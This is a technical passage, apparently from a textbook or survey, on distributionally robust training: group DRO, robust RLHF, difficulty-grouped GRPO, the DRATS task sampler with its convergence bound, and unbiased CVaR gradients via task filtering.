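With standard settings, networks trained on the mean loss correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. Their average loss and largest group loss were both close to zero, so they were nearly optimal for both objectives. Their poor worst-group accuracy appeared only on new examples. On Waterbirds, the mean-trained network classified every training photograph correctly, but only 60% of the test photographs in its worst group.

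Two kinds of regularisation prevented the perfect fit. One was a much stronger penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters, 10,000 times the default for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The other was early stopping, after one pass through the images instead of 300 or 50, and after three passes through the sentences instead of 20. Sagawa and colleagues measured these test accuracies, in per cent:

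| Problem | Regularisation | Average: mean objective | Average: group DRO | Worst group: mean objective | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
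| CelebA | early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Without extra regularisation, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, but it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless say it made little or no difference on all three. Perhaps the group weights mattered early in training, while there were still losses to reduce, and affected which of the many perfectly fitting networks training produced.

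On both image problems, regularisation alone lowered accuracy on the worst group, while on MultiNLI it changed almost nothing. A restricted network cannot fit every example, and errors in a rare group add least to the mean loss. With the strong penalty, the network trained on the mean objective got only 35.7% of the worst group right on the Waterbirds *training* set, while group DRO reached 97.5%. Regularisation helps by bringing test accuracy closer to training accuracy, but it also forces a trade-off between groups, and the objective determines which groups the network fits well.

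The rows with regularisation exaggerate the benefit of group DRO, since nobody would deploy a mean-trained network that is right only 6.7% of the time in one group. Compared with the best mean-trained network in the table, group DRO still makes large gains, raising worst-group accuracy by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. It lowers average accuracy by at most about 4 points.

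Small groups also generalise less well than large ones. With the strong penalty, accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 photographs and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so training pushes the small group's loss lower. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about 1 point.

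### How much equal sampling achieves

The TR-MAML experiments left open how much of the benefit came from the adversary and how much from sampling every task equally often. For group DRO there is an answer. Sagawa and colleagues trained a third network that drew each group with equal probability but had no adaptive weights, and tuned the regularisation for all three. The worst-group accuracies were:

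| Problem | Mean objective | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the images, equal sampling accounts for most of the improvement, and the remaining 3 to 6 points are no more than about two standard errors. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than the mean objective, apparently because the network concentrated on a rare group at the expense of others. Adaptive weights gained 11 points there. Equal weights are only a guess at the right ones, since some small groups are easy. When losses are not convex, there may be no fixed weights that lead to the minimax solution, as in the earlier example with three policies.

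All these results depend on tuning with a validation set that has group labels. The Waterbirds validation set was also more balanced than the training data, and Sagawa and colleagues expect tuning to be noisier without that balance.

### What carries over to policies

Overfitting of this kind requires a fixed set of examples that the network sees repeatedly. A simulator can produce a new episode every time. If it also draws new masses and frictions within each group, the policy has nothing to memorise, and its average return in a group during training is a fair estimate of its return on new tasks from that group. The worst-group loss then reaches zero only if the policy performs well on that group, so group DRO should need less regularisation. The policy can still overfit when the tasks come from a fixed list, such as 50 terrain maps.

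The trade-off between groups still arises when training policies. A policy with limited capacity or training time cannot master every condition, and the mean objective lets it fail in the rare ones. Sampling conditions equally is the obvious first remedy, because a simulator can generate wet floors as easily as dry ones.

Averaging returns within groups also reduces the effect of unlucky episodes. If an update runs 256 episodes in eight equally sampled groups, each group average covers 32 episodes, and its random error is less than a fifth of a single episode's. Ranking the eight averages is therefore much more reliable than ranking 256 single returns, but each average hides real differences between the tasks in its group.

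### What a poor choice of groups hides

The earlier table of ten tasks and two policies shows what can go wrong. Three ways of grouping the tasks give these worst-group returns, in metres:

| Grouping | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| By floor (dry or wet) | 62 | 57 |
| By load (five groups) | 54 | 41 |
| 6 and 8 kg on a wet floor, against the rest | 21 | 33 |

Grouping by floor or by load makes policy A look better and hides how badly it does on two tasks. The failure comes from the combination of load and floor. Only a group for that combination reveals it, so someone has to suspect the combination matters before choosing the groups.

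Finer groups make such a failure easier to catch, but each one has less data. In theory, they also slow down training. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues show that after $T$ updates with $m$ groups, the gap between the worst-group loss and its best possible value is at most proportional to $m/\sqrt{T}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Going from 4 to 64 groups therefore requires at least 256 times as many updates for the bound to guarantee the same gap.

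Roughly correct groups may be good enough. In one CelebA experiment, the training labels recorded whether a person wore lipstick instead of whether the person was a man, along with four irrelevant features such as glasses, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9% with these groups, 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with the mean objective. Lipstick is a close substitute for the missing label, so the experiment does not show what happens when the groups fail to capture the relevant feature at all.

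### Robust training from human preferences

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model is the policy, a prompt is the task and a response is the episode. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer, and its scores are the policy's rewards.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) protects this procedure against a change in the prompts without defining any groups. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution within a *total variation distance* $\rho$ of the training data, so the adversary can move a share $\rho$ of the probability from any examples to any others. A solver finds the worst weights within each batch, and the update uses them. In a batch of ten with $\rho=0.2$, the two examples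 with the lowest losses drop from a weight of 0.1 each to zero, and all of that weight goes to the example with the highest loss, raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 even though it may simply be mislabelled.

In each experiment, the baseline was the same training method without reweighting. RewardBench tests how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. With the two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the baseline averaged 72.3% and the robust version 72.9% at $\rho=0.2$, a difference within the error margins. Accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, but accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. The average dropped to 61.0% at $\rho=0.4$ and to 46.4%, about the level of guessing, at $\rho=1$. A single run is weak evidence here, since one model trained at $\rho=0.4$ scored between 71% and 85% on every reasoning subset, but the average reasoning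 score over five runs was 52.1%.

To train the policy itself, Mandal and colleagues reweighted PPO and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a reward model. They tested on two datasets not used in training, HHH Alignment and MT Bench. Robust PPO gained 1 to 2 points on both at $\rho=0.1$ but fell slightly below standard PPO on both at $\rho=0.2$. DPO benefited more, rising from 61.1 to 64.4 on MT Bench at $\rho=0.4$. But the best $\rho$ on HHH Alignment was 0.8, so a designer who doesn't know the new prompts would not know which value to choose. DPO also improved by up to 3.6 points on held-out data from the training source, where there is no shift, so part of its gain must have another cause, such as more effective training on hard examples.

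Error can come from the reward function as well as the prompts. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts the ambiguity set around the reward function instead.

### Difficulty as the group

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so training needs no reward model. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained on about 14,000 such problems and sorted them into ten groups by difficulty. They measured difficulty by how often at least one of eight sampled answers had recently been correct. This measure needs no difficulty labels, and a prompt moves to another group as the model improves.

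Their baseline was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. (The "group" in its name is this set of answers.) An answer with reward $r_j$ gets the *advantage*

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

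They tested two changes separately. Prompt-GDRO keeps a running average of the loss in each difficulty group and multiplies the advantages by a weight that grows exponentially with it. Rollout-GDRO changes the number of answers instead, giving each prompt between 2 and 12, with an average of 4 as in the baseline. The reasoning behind it is that extra answers are most useful where the gradient is noisy. If $p_b$ is the share of prompts in group $b$, $v_b$ the variance of the gradient from one answer and $\bar n$ the average number of answers, total noise is lowest at

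$$n_b=\bar n\,\frac{\sqrt{v_b}}{\sum_j p_j\sqrt{v_j}}.$$

If two equally common groups have variances of 1 and 9, the best allocation gives them 2 and 6 answers respectively, for an average variance of 1.0, compared with 1.25 if each gets 4. Rollout-GDRO learns its allocation by trial and error during training, and the estimated noise was 23 to 37% lower than with equal numbers of answers. Panaganti and colleagues write that some prompts received up to ten times as many answers as in the baseline, but the limit of 12 answers allows at most three times as many.

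The next table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct, averaged over several benchmarks, for three sizes of the Qwen3 model:

| Parameters | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The average improves by 5 to 7 points, or 9 to 13% in relative terms. The gains are consistent across model sizes, but Panaganti and colleagues compare the best checkpoint of each run and don't report the spread between runs. They report worst-group accuracy only for a small study on the MATH benchmark, where it was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a version of group DRO that uses fixed classes of problems, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

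Prompt-GDRO shifted weight towards groups where the model already found a correct answer in 60 to 90% of attempts, not towards the hardest prompts. This may help learning, since prompts that the model never solves produce no gradient, but it is not worst-group training. Grouping by difficulty also does not protect any particular subject. If a model kept failing at geometry, its geometry problems would stay in the groups with low success rates, mixed with everything else it cannot solve.

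### Why the GRPO loss misleads the weights

The way GRPO computes its loss may explain where those weights went. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that the loss can be zero whether all answers to a prompt are wrong or all are right, because every advantage is then zero. Just after sampling, the loss is in fact zero at any success rate, apart from a penalty for drifting away from the original model, because advantages always average zero within a prompt. An adversary that looks for high losses therefore gets little information about difficulty.

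Ramesh and colleagues compute the weights from the rewards themselves. Their groups are named kinds of problem, such as Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic), Zebra (logic puzzles) and ARC (finding the rule behind a pattern). When they weighted strictly by which task was worst, almost all the weight went to one task until another became the worst, and Countdown got almost no weight for long periods. The weights stayed more balanced when the calculation also included how much each task had improved in the last update.

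Correct weights still do not guarantee the intended training mix. A prompt produces no gradient if all its answers get the same reward. Suppose a batch contains 50 prompts each from tasks A and B, and this happens on 80% of A's prompts and 20% of B's. Then only 10 prompts from A produce a gradient, compared with 40 from B, so A's share is 20% instead of half. Ramesh and colleagues' sampler accounts for these lost prompts when it builds a batch, so that the task proportions among the remaining prompts match the weights.

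With models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the full method raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 points over GRPO, but by only 6 points over DAPO. DAPO is the fairer comparison because it is a variant of GRPO that already discards prompts without a gradient and draws new ones. Average accuracy stayed competitive. For robots, *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) changes how often the policy trains on each task instead of weighting the loss.

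## DRATS: sampling tasks by their distance from a target return

DRATS, short for distributionally robust adaptive task sampling, keeps a probability for each task on a fixed list and uses these probabilities to sample tasks for training episodes. Corrado and colleagues designed it for multi-task reinforcement learning, in which one agent learns several skills, such as opening a window and inserting a peg. The usual practice is to give every task the same number of episodes, so the agent keeps training on easy tasks long after it has solved them and trains too little on hard ones.

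Group DRO and TR-MAML compare tasks by their losses, which makes little sense if the tasks have different reward scales. In one of the DRATS experiments, a simulated swimmer task counts as solved at a return of 90 and a humanoid task at 5,000. A rule that always trained on the task with the lowest return would keep choosing the swimmer even after its task was solved. DRATS instead measures how far each task's return is from a target.

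### From a target on every task to the largest shortfall

Let $J_i(\theta)$ be the policy's expected return on task $i$ and $J_i^{\text{ref}}$ the target return. Corrado and colleagues start from a *feasibility problem*, which asks for any policy that reaches every target:

$$\text{find }\theta\text{ such that } J_i(\theta)\ge J_i^{\text{ref}}\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n.$$

The *return gap* is $g_i(\theta)=J_i^{\text{ref}}-J_i(\theta)$. A policy reaches every target exactly when its largest gap is zero or less, so one can search for it by solving

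$$\min_\theta\max_i g_i(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_{q\in\Delta_n}\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,g_i(\theta).$$

If no policy reaches every target, the solution is the policy with the smallest worst shortfall. (When each target is the best return achievable on its task, the gap is the policy's regret there.)

In DRATS, $q_i$ is the probability of drawing task $i$. Solving the inner maximum exactly would mean drawing only the task with the largest gap. Corrado and colleagues give three objections to this. Training would switch abruptly whenever another task became the worst. It would waste data, because one task would receive every episode while the agent also needed practice on others. The agent would also have no recent returns from the other tasks, so it could not estimate their gaps well enough to know which task was worst.

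### Limiting how far the sampler can move

They therefore keep $q$ close to uniform sampling. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the uniform distribution is $\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)$. It is 0 when all tasks are equally likely and $\log n$ when one task has all the probability. With a limit $\kappa$ on it, the sampler's problem becomes

$$\max_{q\in\Delta_n}\sum_i q_i\,g_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)\le\kappa.$$

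To solve it, attach a price $\mu$ to the divergence and a multiplier $\nu$ to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ is zero:

$$g_i-\mu\,\big(\log(nq_i)+1\big)+\nu=0.$$

Solving for $q_i$ gives $e^{g_i/\mu}$ times a factor that is the same for all tasks. Rescaling removes that factor, and with $\beta=1/\mu$ the solution is a *softmax*:

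$$q_i^*=\frac{e^{\beta g_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta g_j}}.$$

The *inverse temperature* $\beta$ determines how strongly the sampler prefers large gaps. Suppose three tasks have gaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, measured as fractions of their targets:

| Return gap | Sampling probability at β = 1 | At β = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 8.3% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 91% |

These probabilities correspond to KL limits of 0.03 and 0.77, where the largest possible value is $\log 3\approx1.10$. The scale of the returns matters because, at $\beta=8$, a one-point difference would make one task almost 3,000 times as likely as another, even if raw returns were in the thousands.

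In practice the user fixes $\beta$ instead of $\kappa$, which has the useful side effect of moving the sampler back towards uniform as the agent solves the tasks. For example, if training shrinks all three gaps to a tenth of their size, the probabilities at $\beta=8$ become 26%, 33% and 42%. With a fixed $\kappa$, the sampler would stay as concentrated as before.

Fixing $\beta$ amounts to subtracting the divergence, divided by $\beta$, from the sampler's objective. The policy then minimises a smoothed maximum,

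$$\frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\beta g_i}\Big),$$

which lies between the mean gap and the largest one. For the three tasks it is 0.53 at $\beta=1$ and 0.67 at $\beta=8$, compared with a mean of 0.5 and a maximum of 0.8.

DRATS doesn't have to jump to $q^*$ at once. With a step size $\gamma\le\beta$, each update sets

$$q_i\;\leftarrow\;\frac{q_i^{\,1-\gamma/\beta}\,(q_i^*)^{\,\gamma/\beta}}{\sum_j q_j^{\,1-\gamma/\beta}\,(q_j^*)^{\,\gamma/\beta}}.$$

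Starting from equal probabilities with $\beta=8$ and $\gamma=4$, the hardest task's sampling probability rises to 72% after one update and 84% after two. The update is exponentiated, like group DRO's, but it also pulls the probabilities towards uniform. If the gaps stay constant, the probabilities settle at $q^*$, whereas group DRO's weights keep shifting until one group has nearly all the weight.

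A minimum probability for each task also keeps the agent from forgetting solved tasks. In the larger experiments it was $1/(4n)$, which reserves a quarter of all episodes for equal sampling. Even with an unlimited $\beta$, the sampler then maximises three quarters of the largest gap plus one quarter of the mean gap, instead of the largest gap alone.

### Why more episodes are better than a larger weight

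One could train for the same objective by drawing tasks uniformly and multiplying each task's loss by $nq_i$. The average gradient would be identical, but it would usually be noisier. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, derived the variance of both estimates. If $s_i$ is the mean squared length of the gradient from one episode of task $i$, the mean squared length of a sampled gradient is

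$$\sum_i q_i s_i\;\;\text{(resampling)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n\sum_i q_i^2 s_i\;\;\text{(reweighting)}.$$

If ten tasks have equal $s_i$, and one has probability 0.55 while the other nine have 0.05 each, the second sum is 3.25 times the first.

In an example from An and colleagues, this noise leads training to the wrong solution. The loss has a better minimum at $\theta=1$ and a worse one at $\theta=-1$. Examples from group 2 pull towards $\theta=1$. They should count for 60% of the loss but make up only 10% of the data, so each one gets a weight of 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, an update on such an example moves $\theta$ by three times its distance to the minimum, so it overshoots and ends up twice as far away. A run that starts at 1.1 goes to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2, then drifts to the worse minimum. With resampling, group 2 comes up in 60% of updates with a weight of 1, and $\theta$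 stays near 1.

Reinforcement learning adds a reason, unrelated to step sizes, to sample hard tasks more often instead of giving them larger weights. More episodes raise the chance of seeing a success, while a larger weight cannot make up for a batch that contains none. Suppose the agent succeeds on the hardest task in 1% of episodes and gets no reward otherwise. In a batch of 200 episodes over the ten tasks above, uniform sampling gives that task 20 episodes and an 18% chance of at least one success. Sampling from $q$ gives it 110 episodes and a 67% chance.

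*Worst-Case-Aware Curriculum Learning for Zero and Few Shot Transfer* (2020) had already pursued a worst-case objective through sampling, using a bandit algorithm that learns which data to draw next. Corrado and colleagues compared sampling with weighting in a small gridworld where an agent has to reach a goal within 15 steps and the distance to the goal increases across four tasks. Over 50 random seeds, weighting needed much more data than DRATS. It also did worse than uniform sampling without weights, because it learned the easy tasks more slowly and these help with the hard ones. For equally accurate gradients, the four tasks needed data in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 4. Uniform sampling has to give every task as much data as the hardest one needs, which takes nearly twice as many episodes in total.

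### Where the targets come from

For the gridworld, the target is 1, the reward for reaching the goal. The other experiments estimate targets during training. In MetaWorld, a benchmark of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, the target starts at 5,000, the maximum reward per step times the maximum episode length. Once the agent succeeds in more than half its attempts, the target changes to the highest return observed so far. The MuJoCo tasks have no definition of success, so they use the highest return observed so far from the start of training.

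Such an estimate can be too low. If a humanoid has never managed more than a few steps, its best return is close to its current one, so the gap looks small. A hopper that once did very well and then slipped a little shows a larger gap and gets the episodes instead. Corrado and colleagues acknowledge that low early estimates can leave a task with too little data while it could still improve.

A target can also be too high. A MetaWorld task that the agent never learns keeps its target of 5,000 and therefore a large gap. With ten tasks and $\beta=8$, one impossible task with a gap of 1 would get 99.7% of the episodes if the other nine were solved, which the minimum probabilities reduce to 77.5%. With 50 tasks and $\beta=3$, it would get 29%. The KL restriction thus reduces the brittleness that reviewers criticised in TR-MAML, but by how much depends on $\beta$.

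Small batches can also make a solved task look unsolved, because the algorithm records a return of zero for any task with no episodes in the batch. If the step size is large, the sampler then moves much of the probability back to that task. In the gridworld, the smallest step size worked best for this reason. Keeping the task's last measured return would probably be a simpler fix than reducing the step size.

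### Robot arms, walkers and the two hardest tasks

Corrado and colleagues compared DRATS with uniform sampling and three adaptive rules. *Learning progress* favours tasks whose returns are changing fastest. *Learning potential* favours tasks where the agent predicts its own return least accurately. *Hard first* trains on a few unsolved tasks with the lowest returns and replaces each task once its return passes a threshold. All methods used PPO and the same minimum sampling probability.

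| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs | Tasks that separated the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 6 simulated bodies | 20 | Ant, Humanoid |
| MetaWorld MT10 | 10 arm tasks | 20 | pick-place, push, peg-insert-side |
| MetaWorld MT50 | 50 arm tasks | 10 | disassemble, pick-place-wall and other hard tasks |

DRATS reached the highest average return on all three benchmarks, and nearly all of its lead came from the worst tasks. In MuJoCo, it was the only method to solve both Ant (a four-legged body) and Humanoid. It gave Ant 40 to 70% of the sampling probability for the first 50 million steps. Corrado and colleagues report that the baselines gave Ant about 30%, which cannot be right for uniform sampling, since each of the six tasks would get about 17%. The baselines made no progress on Ant. Sampling by learning progress was slower than uniform sampling on Humanoid, because the learning curve is flat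 both when a task is finished and when it has barely begun.

On MT10's three hard tasks, DRATS exceeded uniform sampling's final returns after only 6 million steps. On MT50, it sampled the hard tasks two to three times as often as the baselines did and achieved clearly higher returns on them, while learning progress and learning potential did no better than uniform sampling overall. Hard first switches tasks abruptly, and whenever it treated a task as solved and moved on, performance on that task collapsed and the agent had to learn it again.

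This comparison puts hard first at some disadvantage, because hard first was designed for algorithms that store old experience and keep learning from it, and PPO discards its data after each update. But Corrado and colleagues allowed forgotten tasks to return to training and chose the thresholds in hard first's favour. They tuned the methods on MuJoCo but used a single setting on each MetaWorld benchmark, and their text and tables give different values of $\beta$ for two baselines.

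Robustness did not lower average return here, unlike in the hopper task with unknown mass. The MetaWorld network has a separate output layer for each task, so the agent knows which task it faces and doesn't have to compromise between them. Performance is limited mainly by how much practice each skill gets. The experiments test only the training tasks, so they don't show how the method performs on new ones.

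The lack of progress on Ant is harder to explain, since a 30% share of 50 million steps is still 15 million steps of practice. Work on language models suggests one explanation, which is that updates on other tasks change the model between one exposure to a task and the next. *FEAST* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on three text games and compared equal shares with a schedule that gave one game only about 8% of each batch. Even when the second schedule ran long enough for the model to see the same 256 prompts from the neglected game, its score on that game was lower by 10 points for Sokoban, 18 for Mastermind and 2 for Countdown. After 512 prompts the neglected games all scored zero, which may reflect a general breakdown in the longer runs as well as the low share.

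The result supports setting a minimum sampling probability, though it also suggests that the policy learns little from each episode of a task held at that minimum. Zhu and colleagues recommend continuing to train every skill, though not necessarily equally.

### The guarantee and the learner it assumes

Corrado and colleagues prove that the worst shortfall approaches the best possible one at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of updates. For gaps between 0 and $M$ and a suitable step size,

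$$\max_i\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T g_i(\theta_t)\;\le\;\min_\theta\max_i g_i(\theta)+\frac{\log n}{\beta}+\frac{G\sqrt{2\log n}+C}{\sqrt T},$$

where $G=M+\big(1+\max(\beta M,\log n)\big)/\beta$ and $C$ describes the policy learner. For ten tasks, gaps between 0 and 1 and a total error of 0.1, the theorem sets $\beta=46$. Even with $C=0$ it needs about 7,500 updates, and for 50 tasks about 12,700. This grows far more slowly with the list than TR-MAML's bound, partly because the proof assumes exact gaps for every task at every update.

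The experiments used much smaller values, $\beta=8$ on MT10 and $\beta=3$ on MT50. The middle term is then 0.29 on MT10 and 1.3 on MT50, however long training lasts. If the gaps cannot exceed 1, the bound for MT50 is vacuous. Sampling tasks more evenly may well train better, but the theorem does not explain why.

The left side of the inequality averages each task's gap over the whole run, so the final policy may be much worse than that average. In the DR-MAML example, policy A fails completely on task 2, B fails completely on task 1, and C loses 0.6 on both. If training alternates between A and B, each task's average gap is 0.5, which is below the minimax value of 0.6. The inequality therefore holds even though every policy in the run fails one task.

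The constant $C$ hides the strongest assumption. The learner must have *low regret* over the run, which means

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_i q_{t,i}\,g_i(\theta_t)\;\le\;\min_\theta\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_i q_{t,i}\,g_i(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt T}.$$

Its average result, under the sampling probabilities it met, must approach that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. To support this, Corrado and colleagues cite online gradient descent, which takes a gradient step on each new loss as it arrives. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a bound of this form, with $C=\tfrac32 LD$ for losses of slope at most $L$ and a parameter region of diameter $D$. The bound assumes convex losses, a condition that *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) also states in its version of the theorem, but the return gap of a neural policy is not convex in the network's weights.

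Even if the sampling probabilities were constant, the assumption would require training to approach the globally best policy. If training stalls at a policy 0.2 short of the best, the excess stays at 0.2 while $C/\sqrt T$ shrinks, so the condition fails once $T$ exceeds $25C^2$.

For general losses, minimising ordinary regret is computationally intractable, as Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017) point out in *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games*. They replace it with *local regret*, which is low when the gradients of recent average losses are small. Gradient methods can achieve low local regret, but in the gridworld a policy that never reaches the goal may also have a gradient close to zero.

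Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, prove that no deterministic algorithm can make average regret vanish on arbitrary non-convex losses. They show that a randomised algorithm can reduce it at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds by adding noise to the sum of all past losses and minimising the result. The algorithm needs an *oracle*, a subroutine that finds a nearly global minimum each round. *Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics* (2023) uses the same algorithm for its policy learner and states that it depends on the oracle.

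These negative results concern the worst sequence of losses. The sampling probabilities in DRATS may change slowly enough for PPO to adapt, but the proof doesn't establish this. It shows that the sampler works as intended if the policy learner does, and for neural networks, the evidence that the policy learner does comes from experiments.

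## RoML: shifting the sampler towards hard tasks

DRATS keeps a separate probability for every task, so it needs a list of tasks. If a robot's mass can take any value in a range, training almost never draws the same task twice, so a new task has no record of past returns. But a policy that does badly when the robot weighs 7.9 kilograms will probably also do badly at 8. RoML (robust meta-reinforcement learning) relies on this similarity between neighbouring tasks. It describes the sampler by a few parameters, such as the average mass, and moves them towards the values where the policy recently did badly.

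Greenberg and colleagues introduced RoML together with a simpler method, CVaR-ML, which filters each batch much as EPOpt does. One update of CVaR-ML works as follows:

1. Draw $B$ tasks from the task distribution.
2. Run the policy $k$ times on each task, with several episodes per run.
3. Average the returns for each task.
4. Keep the share $\alpha$ of tasks with the lowest averages, and pass all their runs to an existing meta-reinforcement learning algorithm for an ordinary training step.

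EPOpt ranks individual runs, while CVaR-ML ranks tasks and keeps all the runs, good and bad, from the worst tasks. This removes a bias in the gradient.

### How a baseline can reverse the gradient

In ordinary training, a policy gradient can subtract any constant from each return as a baseline. The probabilities of all possible episodes add up to 1 whatever the policy, so the constant cancels on average. PPO and similar algorithms get their baseline from a *critic*, a second network that predicts the return, because a good prediction removes much of the noise in the gradient estimate.

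This freedom disappears when the objective is the CVaR over episodes of a single environment. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-q_\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta\;\big|\;R\le q_\alpha\big],$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability of the episode, $R$ its return and $q_\alpha$ the return at the edge of the tail. Here the baseline has to be $q_\alpha$. Any other value $b$ adds the error

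$$(q_\alpha-b)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta\;\big|\;R\le q_\alpha\big].$$

The expectation in this term is generally not zero, because the policy can change the total probability of bad episodes. If $b$ is below $q_\alpha$, the error pushes the policy towards making bad episodes more common.

Suppose that in one environment a robot falls at once in 5% of episodes, for a return of 0. In 25% it stumbles, with returns anywhere between 30 and 50, and in the remaining 70% it finishes with a return of 100. With $\alpha=0.2$, the tail contains all the falls and the stumbles below 42, and its average is 27. A change in the policy that turns one percentage point of the successes into stumbles lowers the CVaR by 0.17. The gradient formula predicts the following, depending on the baseline:

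| Baseline | Predicted change in CVaR |
|---|---|
| 42, the edge of the tail | −0.18 |
| 27, the average of the tail | +0.27 |
| 0, no baseline | +1.08 |
| 80, the average of all episodes | −1.32 |

With the tail average as the baseline, training would make the robot stumble more often. Larger batches do not help. Tamar and colleagues show that without the correct baseline, the estimate does not converge to the true gradient and the error can be arbitrarily large. Designers of CVaR methods have therefore had to choose between a simple but noisy algorithm with a constant baseline and a biased critic.

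### Why tasks are different from episodes

If the tail is a set of tasks, the policy has no influence over its total probability, which stays at $\alpha$. Within each of those tasks every episode counts, including the successful ones, so their probabilities again add up to 1. The baseline cancels, as in ordinary training:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta\mid\tau\big]\;\Big|\;V_\tau\le q_\alpha\Big]\quad\text{for any constant } b.$$

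Here $V_\tau$ is the expected return on task $\tau$, and $q_\alpha$ is now the expected return at the edge of the tail. (Tasks do enter and leave the tail as the policy changes, but the EPOpt section explained why this has no effect to first order.)

If the stumbling robot's environment is one of the tail tasks, turning one percentage point of successes into stumbles changes its expected return by $0.01\,(40-b)-0.01\,(100-b)=-0.6$ for any value of $b$. CVaR-ML can therefore pass its tasks to any policy-gradient algorithm, including one that uses a critic.

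The proof assumes that the filter knows each task's expected return, but in the experiments Greenberg and colleagues ran the policy only once per task ($k=1$). A lucky run then makes a hard task look easy, so the filter drops it. The filter thus keeps the runs with low returns, as it would if it selected the tail of episodes, and some of the bias can come back. Running the policy several times per task would reduce this bias but multiply the simulation time.

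### What filtering does to the variance

Even an unbiased filter wastes most of the batch. Let the gradients from tail tasks have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ (in one dimension, for simplicity), and suppose the edge of the tail is known. The variance of the estimated gradient is

$$\frac1B\Big(\frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{\alpha}-\mu^2\Big)\;\;\text{(filtering)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sigma^2}{B}\;\;\text{(sampling only tail tasks)}.$$

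The first variance is at least $1/\alpha$ times the second. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\mu=1$ and $\sigma^2=4$, the variances are $99/B$ and $4/B$, so filtering needs about 25 times as many tasks for the same accuracy. The ratio exceeds $1/\alpha = 20$ because the number of tail tasks also varies from batch to batch.

Tamar and colleagues already recommended sampling bad outcomes more often for this reason, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still lists the discarded episodes among the main limitations of CVaR policy gradients. But sampling only tail tasks requires knowing which tasks they are, and RoML has to learn this while the policy is training.

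### The cross-entropy method

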